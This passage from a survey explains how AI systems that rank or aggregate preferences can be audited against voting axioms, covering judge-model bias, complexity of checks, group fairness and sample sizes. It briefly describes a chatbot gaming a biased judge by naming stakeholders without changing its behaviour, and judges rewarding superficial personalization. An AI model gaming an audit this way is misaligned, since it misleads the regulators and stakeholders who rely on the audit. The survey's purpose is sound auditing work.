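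The first is unanimity: if every voter ranks a above b, so must the result. Voters in a real election almost never agree unanimously about anything, so in most elections this axiom has no bearing on the result. To get a more informative score, Sana and colleagues take every pair of candidates, find the share of voters who agree with the order in the result, and call the smallest of these shares M. The score is

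σ_U = M / (1 − M) if M is below ½, and 1 otherwise.

A score of 0 means that the result reverses a unanimous preference. A score of 1 means that it respects every majority preference.

The second axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the order of a and b in the result may depend only on how voters rank those two. To score it, one removes a candidate, runs the rule again, and counts how many swaps of neighbours would turn the new ranking into the old one without that candidate. After doing this for each candidate in turn,

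σ_IIA = 1 − (total swaps) / (largest possible total).

One example uses a 2022 council election in Renfrewshire, Scotland, with five candidates. Each candidate is removed in turn, leaving four. Two rankings of four candidates differ by at most six swaps, so the largest possible total is 5 × 6 = 30. The Borda rule, which awards points for each place on a ballot, scores 0.93, equivalent to two swaps. Plurality scores 0.80, or six swaps, and the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, scores 0.73, or eight swaps.

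On unanimity, Borda scores a perfect 1.00, while plurality and the single transferable vote both score 0.44. A score of 0.44 corresponds to an M of about 0.31, which means that for at least one pair of candidates, only about 31% of voters agreed with the order in the result. All three rules would have passed a pass-or-fail test on the same election, because none of them reversed a unanimous preference.

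Plurality and the single transferable vote produced the same ranking, so their unanimity scores had to be equal. An auditor can calculate that score from just the ballots and the result. The two methods' independence scores differ because each depends on five more runs, which an auditor with only records could not carry out.

These scores suit AI systems that rank things, such as job applicants or grant proposals. They don't yet apply to a chatbot that writes a paragraph, because the definitions require a complete ranking without ties. A system can also score well without evaluating the candidates. One that always lists them alphabetically gets a perfect independence score, because removing one name never reorders the rest.

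A higher score isn't always better, either. Across 1,070 Scottish elections, Borda most often scored highest on both axioms, but Sana and colleagues decline to call the axioms measures of fairness. They note that stability and deference to majorities can work against responsiveness and the representation of sizeable minorities.

### Judging which output a person prefers

To test participation or Pareto efficiency, an auditor needs to know which of two outputs a stakeholder prefers. The auditor can ask, but few stakeholders will read thousands of pairs of answers. The auditor could instead have a language model pick the output that better fits the stakeholder's stated preferences.

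*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) found that models given short descriptions of people made choices that agreed poorly and inconsistently with those people's own. Models have improved a great deal since, but how well they judge still depends on what they know about the person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of answers, one written to meet a particular user's criteria and the other to avoid them. The best model picked the right answer at most 76% of the time without any information about the user, and 98% to 99% of the time when given the user's criteria.

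This is encouraging for an auditor whose stakeholders have written down what they want, as in the chatbot example. However, Ma and colleagues built their pairs to contrast sharply. Two answers that differ only because one of ten stakeholders was left out will usually be much more alike.

A more specific problem with participation is that model judges can disagree with human raters. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared answers that used facts about a user with generic answers that did not. Human raters found 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. All the model judges scored them higher than the humans did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the human ones at only about 0.37. Several judges gave extra credit to answers that merely mentioned a fact about the user, with a phrase like "Given your interest in machine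 learning".

A participation test makes almost the same comparison, between an answer that used someone's preferences and one that did not. A judge with this bias will tend to favour the answer that used them and so miss violations. A company could exploit this bias by having its chatbot politely name every stakeholder without changing what it does.

Smaller biases are easier to deal with. The model judge in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tended to favor the answer presented first. The researchers ran each comparison four times, varying the order and the labels, and all four results agreed in only 54% to 55% of cases. Averaging over the orders removes the constant bias toward the first answer, but not the inconsistency in individual comparisons.

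How much do such errors matter? Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the arithmetic. Let θ be the true violation rate, q₁ the share of real violations that the judge catches, and q₀ the share of compliant cases that it correctly clears. The rate the judge reports will on average be

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

In their running illustration, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If the system truly breaks the axiom in 2% of cases, this judge will report violations in 31%, nearly all of them false alarms. It would report 30% for a system with no violations at all. Even a judge that clears 98% of compliant cases would report 2% for a flawless system, which is useless to a regulator who has set the limit at 1%.

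The auditor can correct for this by solving for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

To estimate q₀ and q₁, the auditor needs a calibration set, a sample of cases that both people and the model have judged. When violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in these estimates. In the example, if the auditor estimates q₀ as 0.72 instead of the true 0.70, the corrected rate is 5% instead of 2%. If the estimate is 0.68, the corrected rate falls below zero.

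*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected estimates deteriorate sharply as the judge gets worse, and warns against using one calibration set for several systems. A judge may make more errors when grading one company's style than another's. An auditor who calibrated the judge on the first company's chatbot and then used it on both could report a difference between the chatbots that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

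Stakeholders should label the calibration set themselves. Zhang and colleagues had three trained annotators judge answers on other users' behalf, and the annotators agreed with each other only modestly. Lee and colleagues assume that human judgments are correct, which is reasonable for a factual answer but not for a stranger's guess about what a parents' association would like.

Letting the judge abstain also helps. Dong and colleagues found that when models could express low confidence, their high-confidence choices were better than those of human third parties. An auditor could accept the model's high-confidence choices and send the low-confidence comparisons to the stakeholders.

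An auditor could also count only clear violations. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) allows a model's prediction of how much someone values a statement to be wrong by up to a fixed amount, β. If an auditor knew β for a judge that scores outputs, a gap of more than 2β between two scores would show a real preference, even if both scores were off by β. This test would miss smaller violations.

### Seven criteria that need no judge

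Some properties of a system can be tested without knowing what anyone prefers. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) proposes seven such properties for systems that choose which arguments voters see before a binding vote. If thousands of people submit arguments about a new bus route, each voter will read only a short list, and whoever picks the list has a good deal of power over the result.

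| Criterion | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Run the system twice on the same frozen data | Two voters with the same settings and data get different lists |
| Evidence locality | Change an argument outside the declared neighbourhood of the one being scored | The score moves |
| Author blindness | Shuffle the authors' identities | The ranking changes |
| Semantic abstinence | Replace each text with a meaningless label | The list changes |
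| Reproducibility | Rebuild an old list from the archive | The archive shows how people voted but not what they saw |
| Contestability | Break a score down into parts with public evidence for each | The only explanation is another model's output |
| Configurability | Give two voters different settings | The operator imposes one ranking on everyone |

Author blindness, which is close to anonymity, requires that an argument's score not depend on who wrote it, although a policy may count how many different people support something. The auditor shuffles the authors' names among the arguments and runs the system again. If the ranking changes, something like reputation, seniority or a verified account is affecting what voters see.

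Semantic abstinence means the system doesn't read the arguments when it chooses among them. To test this, the auditor replaces each text with an opaque identifier, and the list of chosen arguments should stay the same. If it changes, the system is deciding what an argument means or whether it is any good, which Syed and colleagues think no machine should do for voters in a binding process.

Contestability requires that every score break down into named parts, each traceable to a public record. The proposed rule scores an argument by adding its own endorsements to a weighted share of the endorsements of any arguments it supports or rebuts. In the bus example, one argument has 12 endorsements and rebuts an argument that has 39. At a weight of 0.5, its score is 12 + 0.5 × 39 = 31.5. A voter who thinks this is wrong can challenge the count, the link or the weight. If the system can offer only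 an explanation written by another model, the voter has none of these parts to check.

Syed and colleagues argue that learned rankers, which learn from data what to show people, fail four of the criteria because of how they are built. They fail evidence locality because a score may depend on anything in the data, and semantic abstinence because they read the text. They fail reproducibility because rebuilding an old list requires the exact version of the model that produced it, and contestability because any explanation comes after the fact. Syed and colleagues argue that neither better engineering nor better rankings would fix these failures. In their comparison table, they also mark learned rankers down on author blindness and configurability.

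"By construction" is too strong for some of these. A company could archive every version of its model along with the inputs, and an auditor with access could then rebuild any list. A company could also train a ranker on endorsement counts alone, without using any text. The argument holds best for the rankers that large platforms typically use, and when the public must be able to check the results without the operator's help.

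In simulations that Syed and colleagues ran with artificial voters, meeting the criteria appears to reduce coverage only slightly. Their rule's lists covered about three percentage points less of the available reasons than lists from a method that reads the arguments' labels and selects for coverage. But when every argument contained a genuine reason, the rule's lists covered no more than random lists did. They still put varied reasons nearer the top and included arguments that more people had endorsed.

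All seven criteria concern how a system reaches its result rather than whom the result serves. If each person may endorse several arguments, a rule that ranks arguments by their number of endorsements can meet all seven criteria and still fail justified representation. In the earlier example of nine people, this rule would show the three statements that the same six people support and none that the other three support.

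## Which axioms can be checked with feasible computation?

Even an auditor who knows exactly what everyone prefers may be unable to tell whether an outcome satisfies an axiom, because many axioms cover every possible group of people or every possible alternative, and there can be too many to check. For example, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five comments out of 1,000.

Computer scientists usually call a check feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Some axioms can be checked in polynomial time. For others, a system can satisfy the axiom with little computation, but an auditor who receives only the outcome has no fast way to confirm that it did.

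### Justified representation takes little work

When people have said which items they approve, the auditor counts, for each omitted item, the people who approve it but none of the items the system chose. If any count reaches n/k, where n is the number of people and k is the number of items chosen, the choice fails the axiom. For 1,000 people and 1,000 comments, this takes about a million lookups.

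*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six users and three places for comments. A platform picks the comments with the most support across a red and a blue group, but only two users approve any of them. The two remaining red users agree on a comment, and so do the two remaining blue users. Since 6/3 = 2, each pair is large enough to deserve a place. An auditor can find these pairs from the approvals alone, without a record of who is red or blue. Calculating an impact ratio, by contrast, requires everyone's sex and race.

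However, people rarely say yes or no to every item. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) extend the check to scores in *Question the Questions*. They study deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss a policy in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few.

Each person has a score for every question, and the value of a slate to that person is the score of their best question on it. A group has a complaint if there is an omitted question and a threshold τ such that every member scores the question above τ and no member gets more than τ from the slate. De and colleagues then calculate

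α = (size of the largest group with a complaint) × k/n.

A slate satisfies justified representation if α is below 1, and lower values are better. With 12 people and 3 slots, a group of 4 deserves a question. If the largest ignored group has 5 members, the slate fails because α is 5 × 3/12 = 1.25, but with 3 members α is 0.75 and the slate passes.

The threshold could be any number, but the auditor only has to try the values that the slate gives to the n participants. The simple algorithm goes through every omitted question and every such threshold, and counts the people who qualify. With m questions, this takes on the order of mn² steps. Suppose the 12 people have these scores:

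| Person | Best question on the slate | Omitted question |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| F | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Each of the other six | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A to E qualify at a threshold of 0.5, but only A, C and F qualify at 0.7. No more than five qualify at any threshold, so α is 1.25. F would also rather hear the omitted question, but is not counted with A to E because the definition requires one threshold for the whole group.

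The faster algorithm needs only one pass per question. It takes people in order of how much they want the omitted question, and starts with the highest threshold, 0.9. C comes first, but C's score of 0.9 does not exceed the threshold, so the algorithm removes the people who set that threshold, one by one, until it reaches F's threshold of 0.7. C, A and F then join the group. B's score of 0.7 does not exceed this threshold, so the algorithm removes F and lowers the threshold to 0.5, and B, E and D join. The group now has five people, its maximum size.

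Each person joins and leaves at most once, so the slowest part is sorting people by score, and the total running time is O(mn log n). In the largest session that De and colleagues audited, with 293 proposed questions, the simple algorithm needs roughly 25 million steps and the faster one 700,000. Either can easily check a single slate, but the faster one helps a moderator who wants to compare thousands.

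### Twelve past sessions

De and colleagues audited 12 sessions from three polls, on US political reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. They counted each proposed question as one voter.

| Source of the slate | α, lowest to highest session | Sessions with α above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 |
| Random choice, average of 100 slates | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 |
| Language model, average of 100 slates | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 |
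| Language model, best of 100 slates | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0 |
| Optimiser | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 |

Half of the moderators' slates failed, and three were worse than the average random slate. The worst slate came from a session on chatbots with 11 slots. The largest ignored group there had about 60 of the 293 voters, although 27 would have been enough to deserve a question.

The optimiser picks the slate of participants' own questions with the lowest α. The language model, GPT-4o from 2024, wrote new questions that summarized the proposals. Its average slate was better than the moderator's in ten sessions and worse in two. Its best slate beat the optimiser's in three sessions and tied in three, which is possible because the optimiser could only choose from the participants' questions.

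The optimiser and best-of-100 both choose slates by the same number the audit reports, so their scores are less impressive than they look. De and colleagues partly addressed this by rescoring optimised slates with other text-comparison models, and α stayed low.

### Text similarity as a substitute for preference

None of the participants had scored the questions, so De and colleagues inferred each person's score for a question from how closely its text resembled the question that person had proposed. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity between two lists is the score.

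De and colleagues tested this on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. A duplicate pair scored higher than a non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time, which suggests that the method can detect when two questions ask the same thing. The result is weaker evidence that the scores reflect people's preferences, because someone who asked what new voting machines would cost may be more interested in an answer about gerrymandering. They had only historical data and suggest checking the inferred scores with participants during a live event.

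A requirement also needs to fix in advance how scores are combined, because an auditor could otherwise turn a fail into a pass without changing any data. De and colleagues first considered adding up a person's scores for all the questions on the slate, but almost any slate passed under that rule. Most questions in a poll resemble each other a little, and eight small similarities can easily add up to more than one large one.

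### Groups that deserve more than one item

Justified representation is a weak requirement. If ten people in a hundred deserve one of ten items, the axiom is still satisfied for a group of sixty who agree on everything as long as one member approves one chosen item.

Extended justified representation (EJR) is stronger than justified representation. When k items are chosen for n people, any group of at least ℓ × n/k people who all approve the same ℓ items must include someone who approves at least ℓ of the chosen items. To check this, the auditor has to search for combinations of items that a large enough group all approves, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of items.

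This check is coNP-complete. When an outcome fails, anyone who knows the neglected group and its shared items can prove it quickly. But no known method can always quickly find such a group or confirm that there is none, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This limit applies to the worst case, so an auditor can still try every combination when there are few items, and good software handles many larger cases.

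Satisfying EJR is much easier than testing for it. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget and repeatedly buys the item that costs its supporters least relative to the benefit they get. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, proves that the method's results meet a requirement even stronger than EJR. *Computational Complexity of Testing Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) shows that a fast algorithm can satisfy proportional justified representation, which is weaker than EJR but stronger than justified representation, although testing for it is coNP-complete.

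One remedy is to use a different axiom, such as EJR+, which Brill and Peters introduced in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023). Under EJR+, the group only has to agree on one item that the system left out, rather than on ℓ items. For each omitted item and each ℓ from 1 to k, the auditor counts the item's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ chosen items. The outcome fails if any count reaches ℓ × n/k.

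Suppose a system must choose three statements to represent 12 people. Eight of them approve a, b and c, and the other four approve d and e. If the system chooses a, d and e, everyone approves at least one chosen statement, so justified representation holds. But the choice fails EJR+, because b was left out and its eight supporters each approve only one chosen statement, while a group of eight deserves two.

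EJR+ is stricter than EJR, so an outcome that passes it satisfies both. A regulator that requires EJR+ therefore gets a stronger guarantee from an audit that takes less computation. Skowron extends EJR+ to projects with different costs and voters who give numerical scores, as in a city budget. For each unfunded project, the auditor starts with all voters and removes anyone whom the funded projects already serve well enough. If no one who values the project is left, the project passes the check. Otherwise, the remaining voters are the neglected group. This takes on the order of mn²(w + 1) steps, where w is the number of funded projects.

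An auditor may also care about an AI system's decisions over time, because a group can lose a little in each one. Justified representation then becomes hard to check. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) proves that checking it over repeated rounds is coNP-complete, even with only two options. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) gives a demanding redesigned axiom that an auditor can check by counting approvals. If an outcome fails, the check also identifies an underrepresented group.

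### The core

The core is one of the strongest requirements of this kind. It gives each of n people an equal share, k/n, of the k places, so a group S can fill up to |S| × k/n places. A choice W is in the core if no group could use its share to choose another set of items that every member strictly prefers to W. The members may like different items in that set, so the auditor can't just look for items that everyone in the group approves.

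In *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting*, Munagala, Shen and Wang (2022) study how to measure a given choice's distance from the core. They define θ as the smallest fraction of its share that any group would need to pay for an alternative it prefers. The choice is in the core exactly when θ is above 1, because at 1 or below, some group's share covers an alternative it prefers.

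They prove that calculating θ is NP-hard, even when each person approves at most six items and each item has at most two supporters. Approximating it to within a factor smaller than 1 + 1/e, about 1.37, is also NP-hard. In their proof, such an algorithm would have to distinguish cases where a group needs only 73% of its share from cases where every group needs practically all of it. Tolerating small violations therefore does not remove the difficulty.

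They also give a fast algorithm that approximates θ to within a logarithmic factor. It first solves an easier problem that allows fractions of people and items, then rounds the answer to whole ones. With 1,000 items, the constants in their proof allow the true value to be almost 170 times the estimate, though the gap may be far smaller in ordinary cases.

This algorithm can still settle some audits. The fractional answer is never higher than θ, so the choice is in the core if that answer is above 1. If rounding produces a group whose share covers its alternative, the choice isn't in the core, and the auditor can name the group. In the remaining cases, the auditor doesn't know whether the choice is in the core.

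### Proving a pass with a payment table

Researchers did not know until 2026 whether a choice in the core always exists for approval ballots. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves that it does and gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the three researchers. Checking whether an arbitrary choice is in the core is still coNP-complete. A developer could therefore satisfy this axiom every time, while an auditor who saw only the results might be unable to confirm it.

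Becker and colleagues also use a stricter version, core+, that an auditor can check. A choice satisfies core+ exactly when there is a table of imaginary payments that follows four rules:

- Each person has one unit of money, which they divide between chosen items they approve and a reserve.
- Nobody pays more for any single item than they keep in reserve.
- No chosen item collects more than n/k.
- The supporters of each omitted item hold less than n/k in reserve between them.

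In the earlier example with nine people and three places, six approve p, q and r, and three approve only s. Suppose the system chooses p, q and s. Each of the six can pay ⅓ for p and ⅓ for q and keep ⅓. Each of the other three can pay ½ for s and keep ½. The payments total 2 for p, 2 for q and 1.5 for s, all below the limit of 9/3 = 3. The six supporters of the omitted item r keep a total of 2, also below 3, so the choice satisfies core+. If the system chooses p, q and r instead, the three supporters of s have nothing to pay for and keep a total of 3, which breaks the last rule.

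The table shows that no group has a complaint. Suppose some group prefers another set of items, T. Let each member pay the amount they already pay for any item in T that the system chose, and their whole reserve for each new item in T that they approve. Every member approves at least one more item in T than in the system's chosen set, and none of their existing payments is larger than their reserve, so each member pays at least one unit in total. But no item in T can collect more than n/k, and the new ones collect less. The group therefore has fewer than |T| × n/k members, too few to deserve |T| items.

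Anyone can check a finished table with simple arithmetic. The auditor can search for one without the developer's help, using linear programming, a standard optimisation method that runs in polynomial time. If no table exists, the choice fails core+ but might still be in the ordinary core. A regulator who wants a definite verdict would have to require core+ rather than the ordinary core.

### Pareto efficiency

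Checking Pareto efficiency is easy when a system picks a single winner, because the auditor only has to compare the winner with every other option.

When the system picks several items, the alternatives are other whole sets, and comparing items one at a time isn't enough. Aziz, Lang and Monnot (2018), in *Computing and Testing Pareto Optimal Committees*, give an example in which four people rank four options:

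| Choice | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | a | b | b |
| Second | c | d | c | d |
| Third | b | b | a | a |
| Fourth | d | c | d | c |

Suppose the system picks c and d. No single swap benefits everyone. For example, person 3 ranks c above a, and person 1 ranks c above b. Yet all four people would be better off with a and b. In general, the auditor may have to consider replacing any number of items at once, and Aziz and colleagues prove that the check is coNP-complete, even when people only approve or disapprove of each item.

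Choosing the k items with the most approvals takes little computation and always gives a Pareto-efficient set, because any set that was better for someone and worse for nobody would have more approvals in total. But this rule also left three of the nine people with nothing, so it can violate justified representation. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Dong that no polynomial-time algorithm can always satisfy both axioms, unless the supposedly hard problems behind these results turn out to be easy.

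The structure of people's preferences sometimes makes Pareto optimality easier to check. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as from left-wing to right-wing, and each person approves one unbroken stretch of it. *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Schünke, 2026) shows that checking single swaps is then sufficient. The same holds if the people can be ordered so that each option's supporters are next to each other. An auditor could test for either pattern first.

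Conditional preferences can make the problem worse. For example, a parent might want a chatbot to mention scholarships only if it lists private universities. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) shows that checking Pareto efficiency is coNP-complete for preferences of this kind as well. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible answers, and each extra feature doubles the number.

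### Ties

An auditor should also know when axioms cannot all be satisfied. Anonymity requires a system to treat voters equally, and neutrality requires it to treat options equally, so that swapping the names of the options swaps the result. If one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, a system that must name one winner cannot satisfy both axioms.

*Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2024) shows how to determine whether a particular profile has this problem. For many kinds of partial ballots, this is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. The fastest known algorithms for comparing networks in this way run in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than trying every possibility. When everyone ranks every option, the profile can be checked in polynomial time.

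### Fairness across overlapping groups

Demographic parity is easy to check for a few groups because the auditor only compares approval rates, but this check can miss disparities within those groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A system that approves every black man and white woman but rejects every black woman and white man has the same 50% approval rate for men, women, black people and white people.

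New York's bias audits would catch this case because they cover combinations of sex and race, but they would miss a gap that appears only when the auditor adds age or disability. A set of d yes-or-no attributes can define 2^d groups, which is 1,024 for ten attributes and about a trillion for forty.

Kearns and colleagues allow for small groups and small gaps with one formula. If a group g makes up a share a(g) of the population, and its approval rate differs from the overall rate by b(g), the system is fair when

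a(g) × b(g) ≤ γ for every group g,

where γ is the tolerance. In the example, black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 percentage points below the average, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The number of records the auditor needs is manageable, because it grows roughly in proportion to d, not 2^d. Finding the worst group is the difficult part. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a standard machine learning problem, which here means finding a rule that predicts the system's decisions from protected attributes somewhat better than chance. The two problems are equivalent because membership of a group helps to predict the decisions if the system treats that group differently, and a rule that predicts the decisions well describes a group that the system treats differently.

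Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method solves this learning problem in every case, even for groups as simple as "women over 50 with a disability". But the requirement can be trivial to satisfy, since a lender that approves everyone treats all groups the same.

The equivalence also gives auditors a practical method. They can train an ordinary model, such as a regression, to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. Kearns and colleagues used this method on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes to train classifiers with similar false-positive rates across a very large family of groups.

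Later work has not overturned the worst-case result, but it has strengthened the case for searching. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the audit problem as tractable with standard machine-learning methods. It also cites 2019 experiments in which common techniques for making classifiers fairer often equalized results for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

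If the search finds a group and the auditor confirms the gap on fresh data, that proves a violation. If the search finds nothing, a better search might still find a violation. The requirement must also limit which groups count. If every conceivable group counted, any system that makes mistakes would fail, because the people it got wrong would themselves be a group it treats unfairly.

### Data and computation for each axiom

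In the table, "fast" means polynomial time. Running times are worst-case and assume that the auditor already has the data. For anonymity, participation and envy-freeness (nobody prefers another user's results to their own), the number of queries is usually a bigger obstacle than the computation.

| Requirement | Data the auditor needs | Checking | Achieving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency, one winner | Everyone's ranking | Fast | Fast |
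| Pareto efficiency, several items | Approvals or rankings | coNP-complete | Fast |
| Justified representation, approvals | Approvals | Fast | Fast |
| Justified representation, scores | Each person's score for each item | Fast, O(mn log n) | NP-hard to find the slate with the lowest α |
| Extended justified representation | Approvals | coNP-complete | Fast |
| EJR+ | Approvals | Fast | Fast |
| Core | Approvals | coNP-complete, and hard to approximate closely | Fast |
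| Core+ | Approvals | Fast, by linear programming | Fast |
| Anonymity or participation, one comparison | Two runs of the system, and for participation the person's preference between the results | Fast | Fast |
| Demographic parity, a few groups | Decisions and group membership | Fast | Fast, for example by approving everyone |
| Demographic parity, all combinations of many attributes | Decisions and protected attributes | Hard in the worst case, though standard learning methods often work | Fast, for example by approving everyone |

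## How many queries does a black-box test need, and what does a pass show?

An axiom covers every possible case, so one genuine violation proves that a system does not satisfy it. Passes prove that the system does satisfy it only if the auditor tries every case, which is feasible for the earlier vote with three voters and three options, but hardly with ten voters.

A pass can still show that violations are rare. Suppose the company answers every query honestly, and the auditor draws cases at random from a fixed source, such as last year's public consultations. If the system violates the axiom in a share θ of those cases, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

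(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ ≈ 3/n.

An auditor who finds no violations in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. A system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the auditor needs 30,000 clean trials.

If the auditor finds one violation in the 3,000 trials, the limit rises only to about 0.16%. That violation proves the system fails the axiom, but a regulator who tolerates a violation rate of 1% would still accept the system. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a system that handles a million cases a year could violate the axiom a thousand times.

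The trials must be independent. In the earlier example of a university chatbot with ten stakeholders, 200 student questions gave 2,000 comparisons. The ten comparisons for one question are likely to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count each question as one trial. If none of the 200 questions produces a violation, the share of questions with any violation is below about 1.5%.

### Cases where the axiom applies

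Many axioms restrict the outcome only in unusual cases. If ten voters rank three options at random, Pareto efficiency rules out an option in only about 0.6% of profiles, because every voter must rank the same rival above it. A test of 3,000 random profiles would therefore include only about 17 where the system could violate the axiom. A pass would show only that the system violates the axiom in fewer than about 16% of such profiles.

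With twenty voters, the axiom rules out an option in about one random profile in 175,000. A system that chose a ruled-out option at every opportunity would have a 98% chance of passing 3,000 random trials. Real preferences follow other patterns, so the auditor should count the trials in which the axiom rules out an option and report that number with the result.

An auditor can also construct such cases, for example by editing real ballots until every voter ranks b above c. Testing three thousand constructed profiles without finding a violation would put the violation rate on profiles of that kind below 0.1%. However, the constructed profiles may not resemble those the system will receive in use.

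An auditor can also search for violations. In the earlier participation example, the fourth voter's ballot changed the winner because the first count was tied. The auditor could start from similarly close contests, change one ballot at a time, and keep the changes that bring the result nearer to a violation. This can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach. It is useful for learned systems because a neural network can imitate a voting rule accurately and still break its axioms.

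An auditor cannot estimate a violation rate from a search, because the search deliberately selects bad cases. If it finds nothing, the auditor does not know whether violations are rare or the search was poor. A thorough audit therefore needs both a search for counterexamples and a random sample to put an upper bound on the violation rate.

### Measuring a gap between groups

For demographic parity, the auditor has to estimate a gap instead of looking for a counterexample. If both approval rates are near one half and the auditor queries n people from each group, the 95% margin of error is

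1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n).

A margin of 5 percentage points takes about 770 people per group. A margin of 1 point takes 25 times as many, or about 19,200 per group. In general, random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries for a margin of ε (Yan and Zhang, 2022, *Active Fairness Auditing*).

When approval rates are near 10%, testing about 280 people per group gives a margin of error of 5 points. That may be too wide, because a gap of only 3 points (10% against 7%) puts the impact ratio below four-fifths. A margin of 1 point would take about 6,900 people per group.

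An auditor who samples applicants as they come needs more of them when one group is small. If the smaller group makes up a share s of applicants and approval rates are near one half, a margin of 5 points requires about 384 / (s(1 − s)) applicants in total.

| Smaller group's share of applicants | Applicants needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,540 |
| 10% | 4,270 |
| 1% | 38,800 |
| 0.1% | 385,000 |

An auditor who can choose which applicants to submit avoids most of these extra queries by submitting 770 from each group, but must first find enough realistic applicants from the smaller group.

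Testing combinations of attributes takes many more queries. With ten yes-or-no attributes, comparing each of the 1,024 groups with the overall approval rate would take about 384 people per group, or 393,000 in all. Each estimate would still have a 5% chance of being off by more than 5 points, so about 50 of them would be. The criterion Kearns and colleagues proposed needs far fewer records, but it permits large gaps in very small groups.

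An average can similarly hide disparities within a group. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that disparities in rare kinds of cases contribute very little to the overall gap. An auditor could therefore measure that gap precisely and still miss severe discrimination against a few people.

### Choosing each query from the previous answers

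Random sampling ignores what the auditor already knows about the system. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a single cutoff between 0 and 1,000, but doesn't know the cutoff. The auditor asks about a score of 500. If the lender approves it, the cutoff is lower, so the auditor tries 250. Ten such queries locate the cutoff to within about one point. With a file of applicants' scores and groups, the auditor can then calculate the demographic parity gap almost exactly, without querying the system about those applicants.

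Yan and Zhang extend this idea to other types of models. The auditor starts with every model the company might be using and, after each answer, discards those that would have answered differently. Once the remaining models all have nearly the same gap, the auditor can report it without knowing which one the company uses. For some simple linear models, learning the model this way takes a number of queries that grows only with log(1/ε) and the number of input features, which saves many queries when the auditor needs a narrow margin.

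In Ajarra and Basu's method, the auditor asks about one person from each group at a time, and the company reveals only how the decisions differ. The auditor skips comparisons whose results follow from earlier answers. In tests on data about criminal reoffending, credit and students, the method generally had a much smaller error after 1,000 queries than direct sampling. It also shows where the disparities are. In the student data, for example, the disparity between men and women was larger for students who had failed past classes.

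These savings depend on knowing what kind of model the company uses. Ajarra and Basu prove that for sufficiently rich families of models, their limit on the number of queries is no better than the limit for learning from random samples. An auditor of a large chatbot has no short list of candidate models, so random sampling remains the safer basis for a numerical limit. Goyal and colleagues instead train a separate model that uses a company's answers to estimate the gap.

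### Outputs that vary and models that change

An auditor can test demographic parity with one query per person even when outputs vary from run to run, because an approval rate is already an average. For other axioms, the requirement must specify whether it covers every output or only average behaviour.

If every output must be Pareto-efficient, one inefficient answer shows that the system fails the requirement, but the auditor may need to repeat a question many times to see one. If the system answers a particular question inefficiently 1% of the time, the auditor needs to ask that question about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing an inefficient answer.

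To test participation, the auditor may have to compare probabilities. Suppose the university chatbot mentions scholarships in 50% of its answers to one question when it has the preferences of the parents' associations, and in 55% when it does not. Measuring this difference to within 5 points takes about 770 runs of each version, for the same reason that comparing two groups of applicants does. An auditor who only wants an average over many questions should use those runs on different questions.

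An update during the audit divides the evidence between two systems. If the auditor finds no violations in 1,500 trials before an update and 1,500 after it, the average of the two versions' violation rates is below about 0.1%. But the upper limit for the new version alone is about 0.2%, because only half the trials tested it.

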